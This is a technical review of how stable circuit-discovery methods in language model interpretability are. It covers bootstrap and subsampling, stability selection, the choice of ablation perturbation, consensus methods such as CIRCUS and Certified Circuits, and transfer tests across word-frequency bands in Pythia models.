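A difference of that size would lower the standard error, and with it the expected number of exchanges, by about a quarter, which would explain only a small part of the gap. On the five shared combinations, the share of exchanged edges falls from about 40% to 14%, and the fresh datasets would have to be roughly eight times as large to explain that drop. But the estimate of 260 prompts is doubtful, because the same calculation for the two Llama models on SVA gives at least 490 and 760. Either the dataset sizes differed between models or the prompts weren't independent. With 500 or more prompts, size alone could explain the smaller gap on SVA.

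The IOI results give a stronger clue. In runs without resampling, the circuit errors of Llama, Llama Instruct and GPT-2 small were 0.65, 0.69 and 0.11, almost the same as under the bootstrap, but on fresh data they were 0.15, 0.22 and 0.03. Chance differences between samples could not produce a drop from 0.65 to 0.15, so something else must have changed. Méloux and colleagues name two sources for their IOI prompts, the dataset published by Hanna and colleagues and the generator written by Wang and colleagues. If they resampled the dataset and used the generator for the fresh data, the experiment compared two populations of prompts. The paper doesn't say whether they did, and a change of settings could also have caused the drop.

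Neither explanation is confirmed, and the second doesn't fit Greater-Than, where the errors are similar in both experiments. Publishing the number and origin of the prompts in each experiment would probably show what causes the gap. A direct test would be to generate one large dataset, take bootstrap samples of 200 prompts from one subset of 200, and compare the results with those from separate sets of 200.

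The circuit errors also don't support Méloux and colleagues' conclusion that the circuits generalise poorly to small variations in the data. They tested each circuit on the dataset they had used to find it, so the error doesn't measure generalisation. The circuits from the original data had the same high error, so resampling didn't cause it.

This uncertainty affects the broadest claim by Méloux and colleagues, who write in a plain-language summary for ICML that two researchers studying the same model and task could easily reach completely different conclusions. If both researchers use the same settings and each collects a new dataset, the average index is 0.79, so about one edge in eight in each circuit would be missing from the other. The claim is more plausible if they also choose different settings, or if their datasets are small.

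### One-edge circuits, larger models and multimodal overlaps

GPT-2 small's perfect score on SVA is almost no evidence of stability, because the circuit has only one edge. That edge must run directly from the input to the output, so the circuit contains no attention heads or MLPs. This is possible because Méloux and colleagues used only prompts like "The worker", in which the noun is the last word and no head has to move information about its number to a later position. The search stops as soon as it finds a connected path, so the direct edge's exact score hardly matters as long as it stays among the top 30. Excluding GPT-2 small on SVA lowers the average index from 0.56 to 0.50 for the bootstrap and from 0.79 to 0.76 for fresh data.

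Méloux and colleagues also conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. On IOI, the bootstrap index was 0.67 for GPT-2 small but 0.39 and 0.34 for the Llama models. But the circuits differ greatly in size. An index of 0.67 for a 20-edge circuit means that about four edges were replaced, while 0.39 for a 7-edge circuit means that about three were. The Llama circuits therefore lost a larger share of their edges but not a larger number. On fresh data, base Llama was almost as stable as GPT-2 small (0.86 against 0.88).

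The Llama circuits are also poor models of the behaviour in several of these experiments. Their answers differed from the full model's on about two thirds of the bootstrap prompts for IOI and on three quarters or more for SVA. If a circuit doesn't reproduce the behaviour, its instability is weak evidence about whether the model's actual mechanism is stable. A high index doesn't make a circuit more credible either. Under the bootstrap, the Llama circuits for SVA had both the highest overlap and the highest error of all the Llama circuits. The three models also come from only two families, which differ in architecture and training as well as in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

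For GPT-2 small, the distribution of the overlaps sometimes had several peaks. Méloux and colleagues interpret this as the procedure alternating between distinct, incompatible circuits that satisfy the scoring criteria equally well. That is possible, but a single edge near the cut-off can produce the same pattern. If every sample selects the same 14 edges, and half of the samples also select a branch of 6 more that depends on one linking edge, then half of the circuits have 14 edges and half have 20. Two circuits of the same size have an overlap index of 1, and two of different sizes have an index of 14/20, or 0.7. The plot would show two peaks, but the circuits would not really be incompatible, because the larger one contains all of the smaller one.

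Very small circuits produce peaks because the index can take only a few values. For two circuits of 7 edges, these are 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.40, 0.27, 0.17, 0.08 and 0. Templates that rely on different edges may also cause peaks if their proportions vary from sample to sample. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to compare the edges of the circuits behind each peak, not just examine the distribution of the index.

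### The bootstrap and its weakness near ties

Resampling a circuit can take little compute. If the researcher keeps the score of every edge on every prompt, each bootstrap sample only requires averaging the scores again and rerunning the selection rule. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, the scores are about 32 million numbers and take up roughly 130 megabytes. This doesn't work for ACDC, because its scores depend on the edges it has already removed, so it has to run again on every resampled dataset.

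The simplest summary of the resulting circuits is each edge's selection frequency, the share of circuits that contain it. These frequencies are more informative than an average Jaccard index. Suppose the circuits have 20 edges on average. In one model, 13 edges appear in every circuit and 14 others each appear in half of them. In another, 24 edges each appear in five sixths of the circuits. If edges enter independently, the average index is about 0.7 in both models, but only the first has a stable core, surrounded by edges that are much less certain. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measures treat all edges as equally important and could miss such a core.

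The bootstrap is unreliable for edges near the cut-off, where it would be most useful. Suppose two edges have exactly the same true mean, and only one can take the last place in the circuit. Ideally, each would be selected in about 50% of bootstrap samples. But in any particular dataset, one edge will have a higher observed mean by chance, and bootstrap samples drawn from that dataset will tend to select the same edge. If the first edge's observed mean is z standard errors above the second's, the first edge is selected in a share Φ(z) of the bootstrap samples. Since z varies from study to study with a standard normal distribution, Φ(z) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In one study out of five, the first edge would have a frequency above 80%, although it is no more important than the second.

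Adding prompts doesn't solve this problem for an exact tie, because it shrinks the gap that arises by chance and the bootstrap's variation by the same factor, leaving the frequencies as scattered as before. For a near tie, adding prompts helps only once the standard error is clearly smaller than the true gap. A frequency of 85% from one dataset therefore can't be read as an 85% probability that the edge belongs in the circuit.

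### Subsampling

Instead of drawing n prompts with replacement, a researcher can draw a smaller number m without replacement. The average of such a subsample has a variance of

(s² / m) × (1 − m/n)

around the average of the full dataset. With m = n/2, this is s²/n, the same as for the bootstrap. Samples of half the data therefore vary as much as bootstrap samples but contain no repeated prompts. They have the same difficulty with ties.

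Ties are easier to detect with much smaller subsamples. With m = n/10, the standard deviation of the gap between two edges across subsamples is three times the standard error of the gap in the full dataset, so a chance advantage in the full dataset has much less effect on how often an edge is selected. If two edges are tied, each is usually selected in 37% to 63% of subsamples, and a given edge exceeds 80% in fewer than 1% of studies.

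Small subsamples overstate how much circuits would vary between full-sized datasets. If the full dataset has 1,000 prompts, circuits from subsamples of 100 will disagree more than circuits from new sets of 1,000 would. For an ordinary average, rescaling the standard error corrects for this. A Jaccard index has no equally simple correction, because it depends on how many edges lie near the cut-off. Researchers who can generate prompts easily avoid the problem by drawing from a large pool, as Wu and colleagues did when they compared CEAP with EAP-IG.

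### Stability selection

Researchers can also use selection frequencies to decide which edges to include in a circuit. In 2010 the statisticians Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced stability selection, originally for choosing the relevant variables in a regression with many candidates. The researcher repeatedly draws half of the data, applies the usual selection rule to each half and keeps only the variables selected in at least a fraction π of the halves. For a circuit, this could mean keeping the edges that rank among the k highest in at least 90% of the halves, instead of the k highest in the full dataset.

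The method comes with a bound on the expected number of false selections:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p),

where V is the number of irrelevant variables that pass the threshold, q is the average number selected in each half, p is the total number of candidates and π is greater than 0.5. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, with 100 edges selected each time and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 0.38. With 1,000 edges selected each time it is 38.

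Researchers should be careful about applying this bound to circuits. Its derivation assumes that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected, and that the selection rule does at least as well as random guessing. Edges in a network are much less alike than the first assumption requires. The theory also counts a variable as irrelevant only if it has no effect at all, whereas nearly every edge in a language model may have some small effect. It assumes that the samples are drawn independently, so prompts from a few templates would make the selection frequencies look too certain. If an approximation overestimates an edge's effect on every prompt, stability selection will select that edge close to 100% of the time.

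Nikankin and colleagues (2025) used a related idea in a shared task based on the MIB benchmark. They bootstrapped the edge scores to find edges with consistent scores, made other changes to the selection step, and reported more faithful circuits. An edge with a consistent score can still be included in the circuit for one sample and excluded for another. In samples of 1,000 independent prompts, the invented edge's average score is almost always clearly positive, but a cut-off of 1.0 would still exclude the edge half of the time.

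A high threshold can also disconnect a working circuit. Suppose the model has two parallel routes for the same information, and sampling noise determines which one the selection rule finds. Each route then appears in about half of the circuits. A threshold of 0.8 removes both and leaves a disconnected set of edges, even though every sample produced a complete route. The researcher therefore has to measure the faithfulness of the stable set itself, preferably on prompts not used to select it.

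Frequencies for single edges can't reveal such alternatives, because they don't record which edges occur together. Méloux and colleagues suggest treating the collection of bootstrapped circuits as a first approximation to a probability distribution over circuits. In the example with two routes, this distribution would have two clusters of complete circuits. The relative sizes of the clusters would be unreliable, because when the routes are nearly tied, the sizes depend mostly on which inputs happened to be in the original dataset.

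## How much depends on the choice of perturbation and other settings?

Researchers can get different circuits from the same model and prompts depending on what they replace an edge's normal value with, how they estimate the effect, and how they select edges. The choice of replacement value comes first because it determines which effect they are estimating.

### What goes in place of the edge's value?

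Ablation means disabling a component. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares most of the methods in the table.

| Perturbation | Replacement value | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matched corrupted prompt | The edge's value on a paired prompt with one relevant detail changed | How much does the output depend on this edge carrying that detail? |
| Zero | Zero | What happens if the edge transmits nothing at all? |
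| Mean | The edge's average value over a set of prompts | How much does the output depend on the way this prompt differs from the average? |
| Position-wise mean | A separate average for each token position | The same, if the edge keeps whatever is typical of the position |
| Resampling | The edge's value on another prompt, drawn at random | What happens if the edge carries information about an unrelated prompt? |
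| Gaussian noise | The edge's value after the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of key words | How much does the output depend on this edge receiving those words clearly? |
| Optimal constant | The constant that keeps the output closest to the full model's on average | How well could the model do without this edge's information about the prompt? |

An example from subject–verb agreement shows how an edge's exact score depends on the perturbation. Suppose the edge carries +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and this value is added to the logit difference between plural and singular verbs. On a plural prompt, substituting the value from a matched singular prompt lowers the logit difference by 2. If half of the prompts are plural, the mean value is 0, so substituting the mean lowers the logit difference by 1. Resampling the value from a random prompt lowers the logit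 difference by 0 or 2, each half of the time.

If every edge worked like this, the matched scores would be twice the mean-ablation scores and the ranking wouldn't change. But suppose another edge carries the value 1 on every prompt, and the model needs it to produce a verb at all. Replacing that value with the edge's value on a matched prompt, its mean or its value on a random prompt leaves it at 1, so the edge scores zero with all three methods, but setting the edge to zero could ruin the output.

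To include the perturbation p in the estimand, let m_p be the value that it puts in:

μ_e(p) = E[Y(x, m_p) − Y(x, M_e(x))].

Exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG can all estimate μ_e(p) for the same perturbation p, with different amounts of error. Changing p changes the quantity being estimated, so a matched-prompt score of 2 doesn't contradict a mean-ablation score of 1. A larger sample or a better approximation shouldn't make the two scores converge.

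### How the perturbation became part of the task

In 2024, Miller and colleagues surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same combination of six choices about how to perturb the model. These choices included the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to patch whole components or single edges.

They then retested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The original test replaced whole components outside the circuit with position-wise means and found a faithfulness of 87%. Patching edges instead of components gave higher scores, and resampling gave lower scores than using the mean. Some combinations gave more than 100% and others less than 0%. Faithfulness also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean. This effect differs from the others because, if the intended replacement is the mean over a population, using more prompts reduces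 the error in estimating that mean without changing what the test measures. Wang and colleagues used only about seven prompts per template, which gives a noisy estimate.

Miller and colleagues' clearest case involves a tiny transformer that a program called Tracr compiled from known instructions, so its algorithm is known. At each position, the model calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every input. The edge that carries this information is needed in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. Conmy and colleagues had tested discovery methods that resample against the edges required under zero ablation, and the methods appeared to miss parts of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the edges required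 under resampling, and made all three methods score edges, all of them recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same decision arises for IOI. Zero ablation can reveal the parts of the model that make it produce a name at all. Replacing activations with their mean over similar sentences keeps those parts working and isolates the choice between names.

Zhang and Nanda had earlier compared Gaussian noise with matched prompts. In one test, GPT-2 XL completed facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and they restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which an influential earlier study had taken as a sign of where the model stores facts. With matched prompts, which replaced the subject with another landmark, the peak almost disappeared. When they varied the number of layers restored at once, the peak was two to five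 times higher with noise than with matched prompts. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, matched prompts gave the sharper peak.

On IOI, noise and name replacement also identified different attention heads. With noise, head 10 in layer 0 appeared to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. The head normally attends from the second occurrence of the name to the first, and this pattern largely vanished when noise corrupted the second name. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise pushes the model into states it never encounters on real text. They recommend matched prompts, which are still common. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, uses them for its methods in a comparison on the MIB benchmark.

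### Removing information without adding any

Matched prompts are hard to construct for behaviours that don't come in neat pairs. Li and Janson looked for a perturbation that works on any task. They distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the output. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the model needs. Spoofing inserts wrong information, for example when resampling makes an edge carry the name "Peter" in a sentence about Mary and John, or when a replacement conflicts with everything else the model has computed. They argue that only deletion measures a component's importance.

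Optimal ablation replaces a component's value with the constant that gives the smallest average loss, where the loss is the distance between the ablated and the full model's predictions. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can achieve a lower average loss, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average over the losses of the constants it might take, and that average can't be lower than the smallest of them. In practice, gradient descent finds the optimal constant only approximately.

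For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling, 33% of that under mean ablation and 89% of that under matched prompts. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the effect measured with the older prompt-independent methods. Optimal ablation ranked components most similarly to matched prompts (rank correlation 0.91), and zero ablation ranked them least similarly (0.59).

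Zero ablation exactly measures what happens when an edge transmits nothing, but it is a badly biased measure of how well the model could do without the edge's information. A study therefore has to state which quantity it is estimating before anyone can judge whether the perturbation is a source of error.

Constants fitted to the task evidently can't repair a circuit made of arbitrarily chosen edges. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* tests this with random circuits. For IOI, their average loss under optimal ablation was 2.72, compared with 0.18 for a circuit found by optimization. For Greater-Than, the optimized circuit had a higher loss under optimal ablation (0.029) than under matched prompts (0.021). This doesn't violate the proof, because a matched prompt depends on the clean prompt and can carry useful information about it, such as the century.

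The best constants also depend on which edges the researcher ablates together. Li and Janson consider it infeasible to recompute them for every candidate circuit, as ACDC would require. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues avoid this by learning one constant vector for each component separately and using it throughout the search. They also minimize the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task rather than the distance from the full model's predictions. Two studies that both report "optimal ablation" may therefore estimate different quantities.

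Li and Janson also repeated the fact-completion experiment with an optimal constant in place of noise, this time looking at attention layers at the last token. The largest effect for a window of five layers rose from 20% to 43% of the lost probability, while the average for windows centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The effect therefore looked less localized with noise, whereas in Zhang and Nanda's comparison noise had produced the sharper peak. A researcher can't predict from the perturbation alone whether the result will look more or less localized.

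### Noise draws and noise amplitude

Gaussian noise has a random factor, the draw, and a fixed factor, the amplitude. Each draw comes from a known distribution, and the researcher usually wants a result that doesn't depend on it. The researcher chooses the amplitude. Averaging over more draws reduces the influence of any one draw, but it doesn't change the amplitude, so the estimand stays the same.

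Suppose an edge's average score over all noise draws has a variance of 0.25 between prompts, and different draws on one prompt add a variance of 0.40. If the prompts are independent, 100 prompts with 10 draws each give a standard error of

√((0.25 + 0.40/10) / 100) = 0.054.

Using 1,000 prompts with one draw each takes the same number of patched runs and gives √(0.65/1,000) = 0.025, so adding prompts is a better use of compute than adding draws per prompt.

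Méloux and colleagues tested nine perturbation amplitudes between 0.01 and 5 in GPT-2 small, measuring the circuit error and the overlap between pairs of circuits at each one. The coefficient of variation of the overlap was highest at an amplitude of about 0.2. They conclude that the set of important components changes with the strength of the perturbation, and recommend that researchers report results across a range of amplitudes.

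A peak in the CV is only indirect evidence of such a shift, because the CV measures how much overlap varies between pairs of circuits, not how high it is. If every pair has an overlap of 0.2, the circuits agree poorly but the CV is zero. If half of the pairs have an overlap of 0.4 and half have 1.0, the average is 0.7 and the CV is 0.43. A peak at an amplitude of 0.2 could mean that some noise draws there are strong enough to change the circuit and others aren't. Showing that the circuit depends on amplitude would require averaging the scores over many draws at each amplitude and comparing the circuits across amplitudes.

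An amplitude of 0.2 probably doesn't carry over to other models either, because the effect of a given amplitude depends on the scale of the embeddings. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda set theirs at three times the embeddings' standard deviation.

### Seven configurations on the same data

Méloux and colleagues also changed the estimator, the aggregation and the perturbation while keeping the data fixed. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each cell contains the number of edges in the circuit and its Jaccard index with a reference circuit, which they call the median circuit. For each task, the median circuit is identical to at least one of the seven circuits. A sum ranks edges in the same order as a mean, and the "clean-corrupted" estimator takes gradients only at the two ends of the path.

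| Estimator, aggregation, perturbation | Greater-Than | IOI | SVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, matched prompt | 23; 0.417 | 3; 0.286 | 18; 0.536 |
| EAP-IG (activations), sum, matched prompt | 17; 0.098 | 12; 0.125 | 24; 0.531 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), median, matched prompt | 10; 0.086 | 6; 1.000 | 21; 0.840 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, mean | 28; 1.000 | 7; 0.182 | 24; 0.960 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, position-wise mean | 33; 0.298 | 6; 1.000 | 22; 0.808 |
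| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, matched prompt | 16; 0.571 | 7; 0.182 | 25; 1.000 |
| Clean-corrupted, sum, matched prompt | 16; 0.419 | 9; 0.071 | 16; 0.577 |

Méloux and colleagues emphasize the lowest values, 0.086 for Greater-Than and 0.071 for IOI, and infer that different EAP variants isolate different artifacts. But each value comes from comparing two configurations that differ in two settings. For the 0.086, sum changes to median and mean changes to matched prompt.

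The indices are also based on small counts. The IOI circuits have 3 to 12 edges, and an index of 0.071 means that a circuit of 9 edges and one of 6 share one edge. Two more shared edges would raise the index to 0.25. Differences in circuit size lower the indices further. For Greater-Than, the index is 0.571 (16/28) even though all 16 edges found with matched prompts are among the 28 found with mean ablation.

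The IOI circuits are small and perform poorly, with answers that differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. All five circuits found with matched prompts had an error of 0.69, although they ranged from 3 to 12 edges and had little in common. The circuit found with position-wise means has the same six edges as one of these five, but its error was 0.82, presumably because Méloux and colleagues tested each circuit with the perturbation they had used to find it. The error therefore seems to depend on the perturbation and hardly at all on the edges. These circuits may be too small to produce the behaviour, so that the model answers much as it would with every edge patched. Measuring the error of an empty circuit would test this. If this explanation is right, the disagreement between the IOI circuits is weak evidence about the model's mechanism.

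The results are more informative where the reference circuit comes from the default settings (EAP-IG on inputs, sum, matched prompt), because every other circuit then differs from it in only one setting. This is true of SVA in the table and, in Méloux and colleagues' results for the other models, of IOI and SVA in base Llama and IOI in GPT-2 small. Across these four combinations of model and task, the average overlap with the default circuit was 0.36 when the estimator changed, 0.79 when median replaced sum, and 0.84 when the perturbation changed. In each combination, all three alternative estimators lowered the overlap more than either alternative perturbation did.

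Some of the gap comes from circuit size. For IOI in base Llama, the clean-corrupted estimator led to a circuit of 448 edges. It contains all 7 edges of the default circuit, but the index is only 0.016 because the circuit is so much larger. The pattern also holds for SVA in the instruction-tuned model, though, where the circuits are closer in size. With the same perturbation, all the estimators approximate the same quantity, so most of this disagreement must come from error in at least some of the scores, which the selection rule amplifies. The comparison could also understate the effect of the perturbation, because it covers only matched prompts, two kinds of mean and, for a one-edge circuit, zero ablation. It leaves out noise and optimal constants.

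### What 330 circuits have in common

In their broadest experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied the type of resampling, the aggregation, the perturbation, the estimator and the pruning together, for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits. Of these, 231 were in at least 10% of the circuits and 94 were in at least 30%. The paper reports that 7 edges were in over 80%, but its list of frequencies has only four above 80% and seven above 70%. The most frequent edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the logits, was in 91.5% of the circuits.

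Méloux and colleagues present the variety of circuits as evidence of instability, and very few edges survive most changes of settings. But the circuits overlap far more than random selections would. The published frequencies imply that the circuits had at least 56 edges on average. Together, 330 random circuits of that size would have covered about 14,000 different edges, but the actual circuits covered only 464. The settings seem to determine which edges from a fairly small pool end up in a circuit. Some of this overlap may come from errors that the gradient methods share.

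The frequencies depend on which settings the researchers included and how often they used each one. An edge with a frequency of 50% may appear in a random half of the circuits, or in every circuit from one estimator and none from another. More than 40 edges have frequencies between 49% and 65%, which could mean that one setting, such as the pruning rule, adds or removes them as a group. Listing the frequencies for each setting separately would help distinguish these cases.

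### Sweeps and multiverse analysis

A sensitivity sweep changes one setting step by step and keeps everything else fixed, including the prompts and any noise draws. It suits settings with a natural order, such as noise amplitude or the number of edges to keep, k. A researcher might find that one edge enters the circuit at k = 40 and stays in it at every larger size, while another enters only at k = 190. This is more useful than a single circuit at k = 200, which would contain both edges without showing that difference.

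A sweep can miss effects that appear only when two settings change together. Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, addresses this by running every defensible combination of choices and reporting all the results. Four estimators, two kinds of aggregation, three perturbations and five circuit sizes give 120 combinations. But if the researcher stores the edge scores, only the 12 combinations of estimator and perturbation require new runs of the model.

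Whether a combination of settings is defensible depends on the stated estimand. If a researcher wants to know which edges carry the repeated name in IOI, a combination with zero ablation measures something else, and its results should be reported separately so that they don't increase the apparent uncertainty. A result that appears in 90% of the combinations doesn't have a 90% probability of being true, since adding ten minor variants of one method would change the percentage.

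### Consensus over thresholds

In *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026), the varying setting is the threshold for pruning. The method starts from an attribution graph, which describes the model's computation on a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly features learned by transcoders, sparse networks that stand in for the model's MLPs, and its edges are the direct effects of nodes on one another. One threshold determines how many nodes to keep and another how many edges. CIRCUS prunes the same graph with B different pairs of thresholds and gives each edge a stability score,

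s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain e) / B.

The consensus circuit contains only edges that score 1. Edges that score at least 0.5 but less than 1 count as contingent, and those below 0.5 as noise.

If the pairs of thresholds simply ran from strict to lenient, each pruned graph could contain the previous one, and the consensus would then be identical to the strictest graph. To avoid this, Parekh combines a strict threshold for nodes with a lenient one for edges, and the reverse. A complete grid doesn't avoid the problem if stricter thresholds only ever remove edges, because it includes the pair that is strictest on both. This may apply to the 5 × 5 grid that Parekh uses to study the distribution of stability scores.

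With nine pairs of thresholds, the pruned graphs had an average overlap of only 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than all the pruned graphs combined, but kept 81% and 89% of the total edge weight in the full graph. These figures come from short prompts about capitals, arithmetic and trivia, 50 for Gemma and 20 for Llama. A later abstract for *CIRCUS* at ICML 2026 reports that the consensus circuits were 28 times smaller and kept 86% of the influence. It also reports that the advantage held on 94% of prompts for Gemma and 95% for Llama, and appeared on 50 reasoning tasks.

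Keeping most of the edge weight doesn't prove that the circuit matters to the model, because the weights come from the same graph that CIRCUS prunes. Parekh also patched the activations of the consensus nodes on 20 prompts. This moved the output 57% as far towards another prompt's answer as patching all nodes from the combined graphs did. Patching an equal number of random nodes moved it 20% as far. The result supports the choice of nodes, but the experiment didn't test individual edges. Stability across thresholds is a weak guide to causal importance, since its rank correlation with the effect of ablation was only 0.29 in a separate analysis with three pairs of thresholds.

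The CIRCUS score is also not an error rate. CIRCUS counts selections as stability selection does, but it uses a fixed list of thresholds instead of random subsamples of the data, so stability selection's bound on false selections doesn't apply. Parekh acknowledges this, and that a different list of thresholds would give different scores.

All the pruned graphs share one prompt and one set of estimated effects, so consensus can't correct an error in those estimates. With cut-offs of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the invented edge should have a stability of 1, because its exact mean of 1.0 is above all three. But its approximate mean of 0.3 is below all of them, so a researcher using the approximation would calculate a stability of 0 and discard the edge as noise.

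In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) vary the data and keep the settings fixed. They delete each example with probability p_del, run the discovery method on the rest, and repeat this many times. They include a component in the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise abstain. With GPT-2 small and EAP-IG, this gave circuits with up to 80% fewer edges at equal or better accuracy.

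Unlike CIRCUS, their method comes with a guarantee. With a chosen level of confidence, a certified decision stays the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.9 and p_del = 0.9, r is 4. Even with τ close to 1, it is only 6, whatever the size of the dataset. A second researcher who generates 500 new prompts may have replaced all 500, which is far outside this range. The guarantee also assumes that the discovery method itself stays the same, so it doesn't cover a change of perturbation or estimator.

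## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same job, for example if each contains one of two parallel routes for the same information. Measures of overlap can't distinguish this case from one in which the model computes the answer in two different ways. To tell them apart, a researcher has to do a transfer test, which means running each circuit on the prompts used to find the other.

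### Copying common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines transfer tests with repeated circuit discovery. Its main task is copying. Each 21-word prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In the corrupted prompt, other random words replace the repeated five, so nothing indicates which word comes next.

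The researchers kept the task the same and varied how common the words were. They sorted words by their frequency in the Pythia models' training text and used four bands, each covering about a 3.5-fold range of frequency, with word length matched across bands. A fifth condition, the control, mixes words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each condition they generated three separate datasets, or draws, and found a circuit for each draw in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, giving 75 circuits in total. The four larger models gave the right word on at least 93% of prompts in every band, while the smallest did so on 30–67%.

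They used ACDC, which removes edges one at a time. Here an edge stays out if patching it raises the KL divergence from the full model's predictions by less than a threshold τ. (The formula in the paper limits the divergence itself, not its rise. But the finished circuits have divergences of 0.21 to 0.71 with thresholds of at most 0.0016, so the rule in use must limit the rise, as in the original algorithm.)

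Redundancy makes the outcome of this procedure sensitive to small differences. If two edges carry the same information, removing the first has little effect, but removing the second as well has a large one, so ACDC keeps only the second. If the effect of removing the first is close to τ, however, a new set of prompts may push it above τ, and ACDC may then keep the first edge and drop the second.

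### A noise floor from repeated draws

Circuits from different bands overlapped by only 0.37 in the largest model. This is weaker evidence that the model treats rare and common words differently once it is compared with the overlap between repeated draws from the same band. The last two columns use the average overlaps to estimate the share of edges one circuit would have to swap to become the other, assuming the circuits are the same size.

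| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Edges exchanged, same band | Edges exchanged, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 11% | 13% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 26% | 28% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 38% | 40% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 35% | 37% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 44% | 46% |

The overlap between circuits from the same band gives the noise floor, which is how much circuits differ when only the sample changes. In Pythia-1.4B, drawing a new sample from the same band replaces about 44% of the edges, and drawing it from a different band replaces only about 2 percentage points more.

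The gaps between the two overlaps range from 0.013 to 0.032, and their 95% confidence intervals exclude zero in all five models. Word frequency therefore seems to affect which edges ACDC selects. But each model's 105 pairs of circuits come from only 15 circuits, so the intervals are too narrow if the bootstrap treated the pairs as independent.

Each draw contains new words and new sequences, so the variation between draws measures how much the circuits ACDC finds change with the prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this variation extraction instability, although that name suggests a fault in the algorithm. Measuring the algorithm's own contribution would require repeating the search on the same prompts, for example with the edges in a different order.

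### Do the circuits work on other bands?

Circuits from one draw worked about as well on another draw from the same band. The ratio of the two accuracies was between 0.99 and 1.02, even though only 21–27% of the circuit edges in Pythia-1.4B appeared in the circuits from all three draws. Circuits were on average only 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate on other bands than on their own, for example 86% instead of 88% in Pythia-1.4B.

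Most of this performance comes from edges that several conditions share. The edges found in all five conditions are not enough in the larger models, and in Pythia-1.4B they reach only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But using the edges found in at least three conditions closes at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges found in all five and the full circuit, in every model above 70 million parameters. These shared edges include most of the heads known to perform copying. Some of these heads attend to the previous word, and others, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

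Another experiment tested the effect of adding edges described as unique to one band to the strict core, but it seems to have added all the edges outside the core, including those found in up to four conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. The first gain matches the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit (0.76), and the two figures also agree in the other four models. If the experiment did add all these edges, it confirms that whole circuits transfer, but it doesn't show that edges unique to one band are useful elsewhere.

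The averages also hide an asymmetry in how well circuits transfer between rarer and more common words. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands reached only 72% on the rarer words. The mean of these figures is 82%, about 6 points below the accuracy of circuits on their own condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the edges in the circuits for more common words. This doesn't explain why rarer words lead to larger circuits. The additional edges may be necessary for processing rare words.

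### How small a difference could the study detect?

The transfer test found a small own-band advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy, which was statistically significant in all five models. Depending on the model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, or about three to six of the 225 test prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the perturbation, because it disappears when they set the removed edges to zero. But zero ablation brings the three models with 410 million or more parameters close to chance, which leaves almost nothing to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, which was larger than in the original test but not statistically significant. So the evidence doesn't settle whether the advantage is an artifact of the perturbation.

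To check that their procedure can recognise two mechanisms, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model should copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised rule, and disabling the MLPs did the reverse.

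In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Accuracy on the other rule was 0.58, compared with about 0.5 for guessing between the two rules' answers. So the procedure can detect a complete separation between attention heads and MLPs. Partial differences, such as one additional head for rare words, would be a harder test.

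### Swapping internal states

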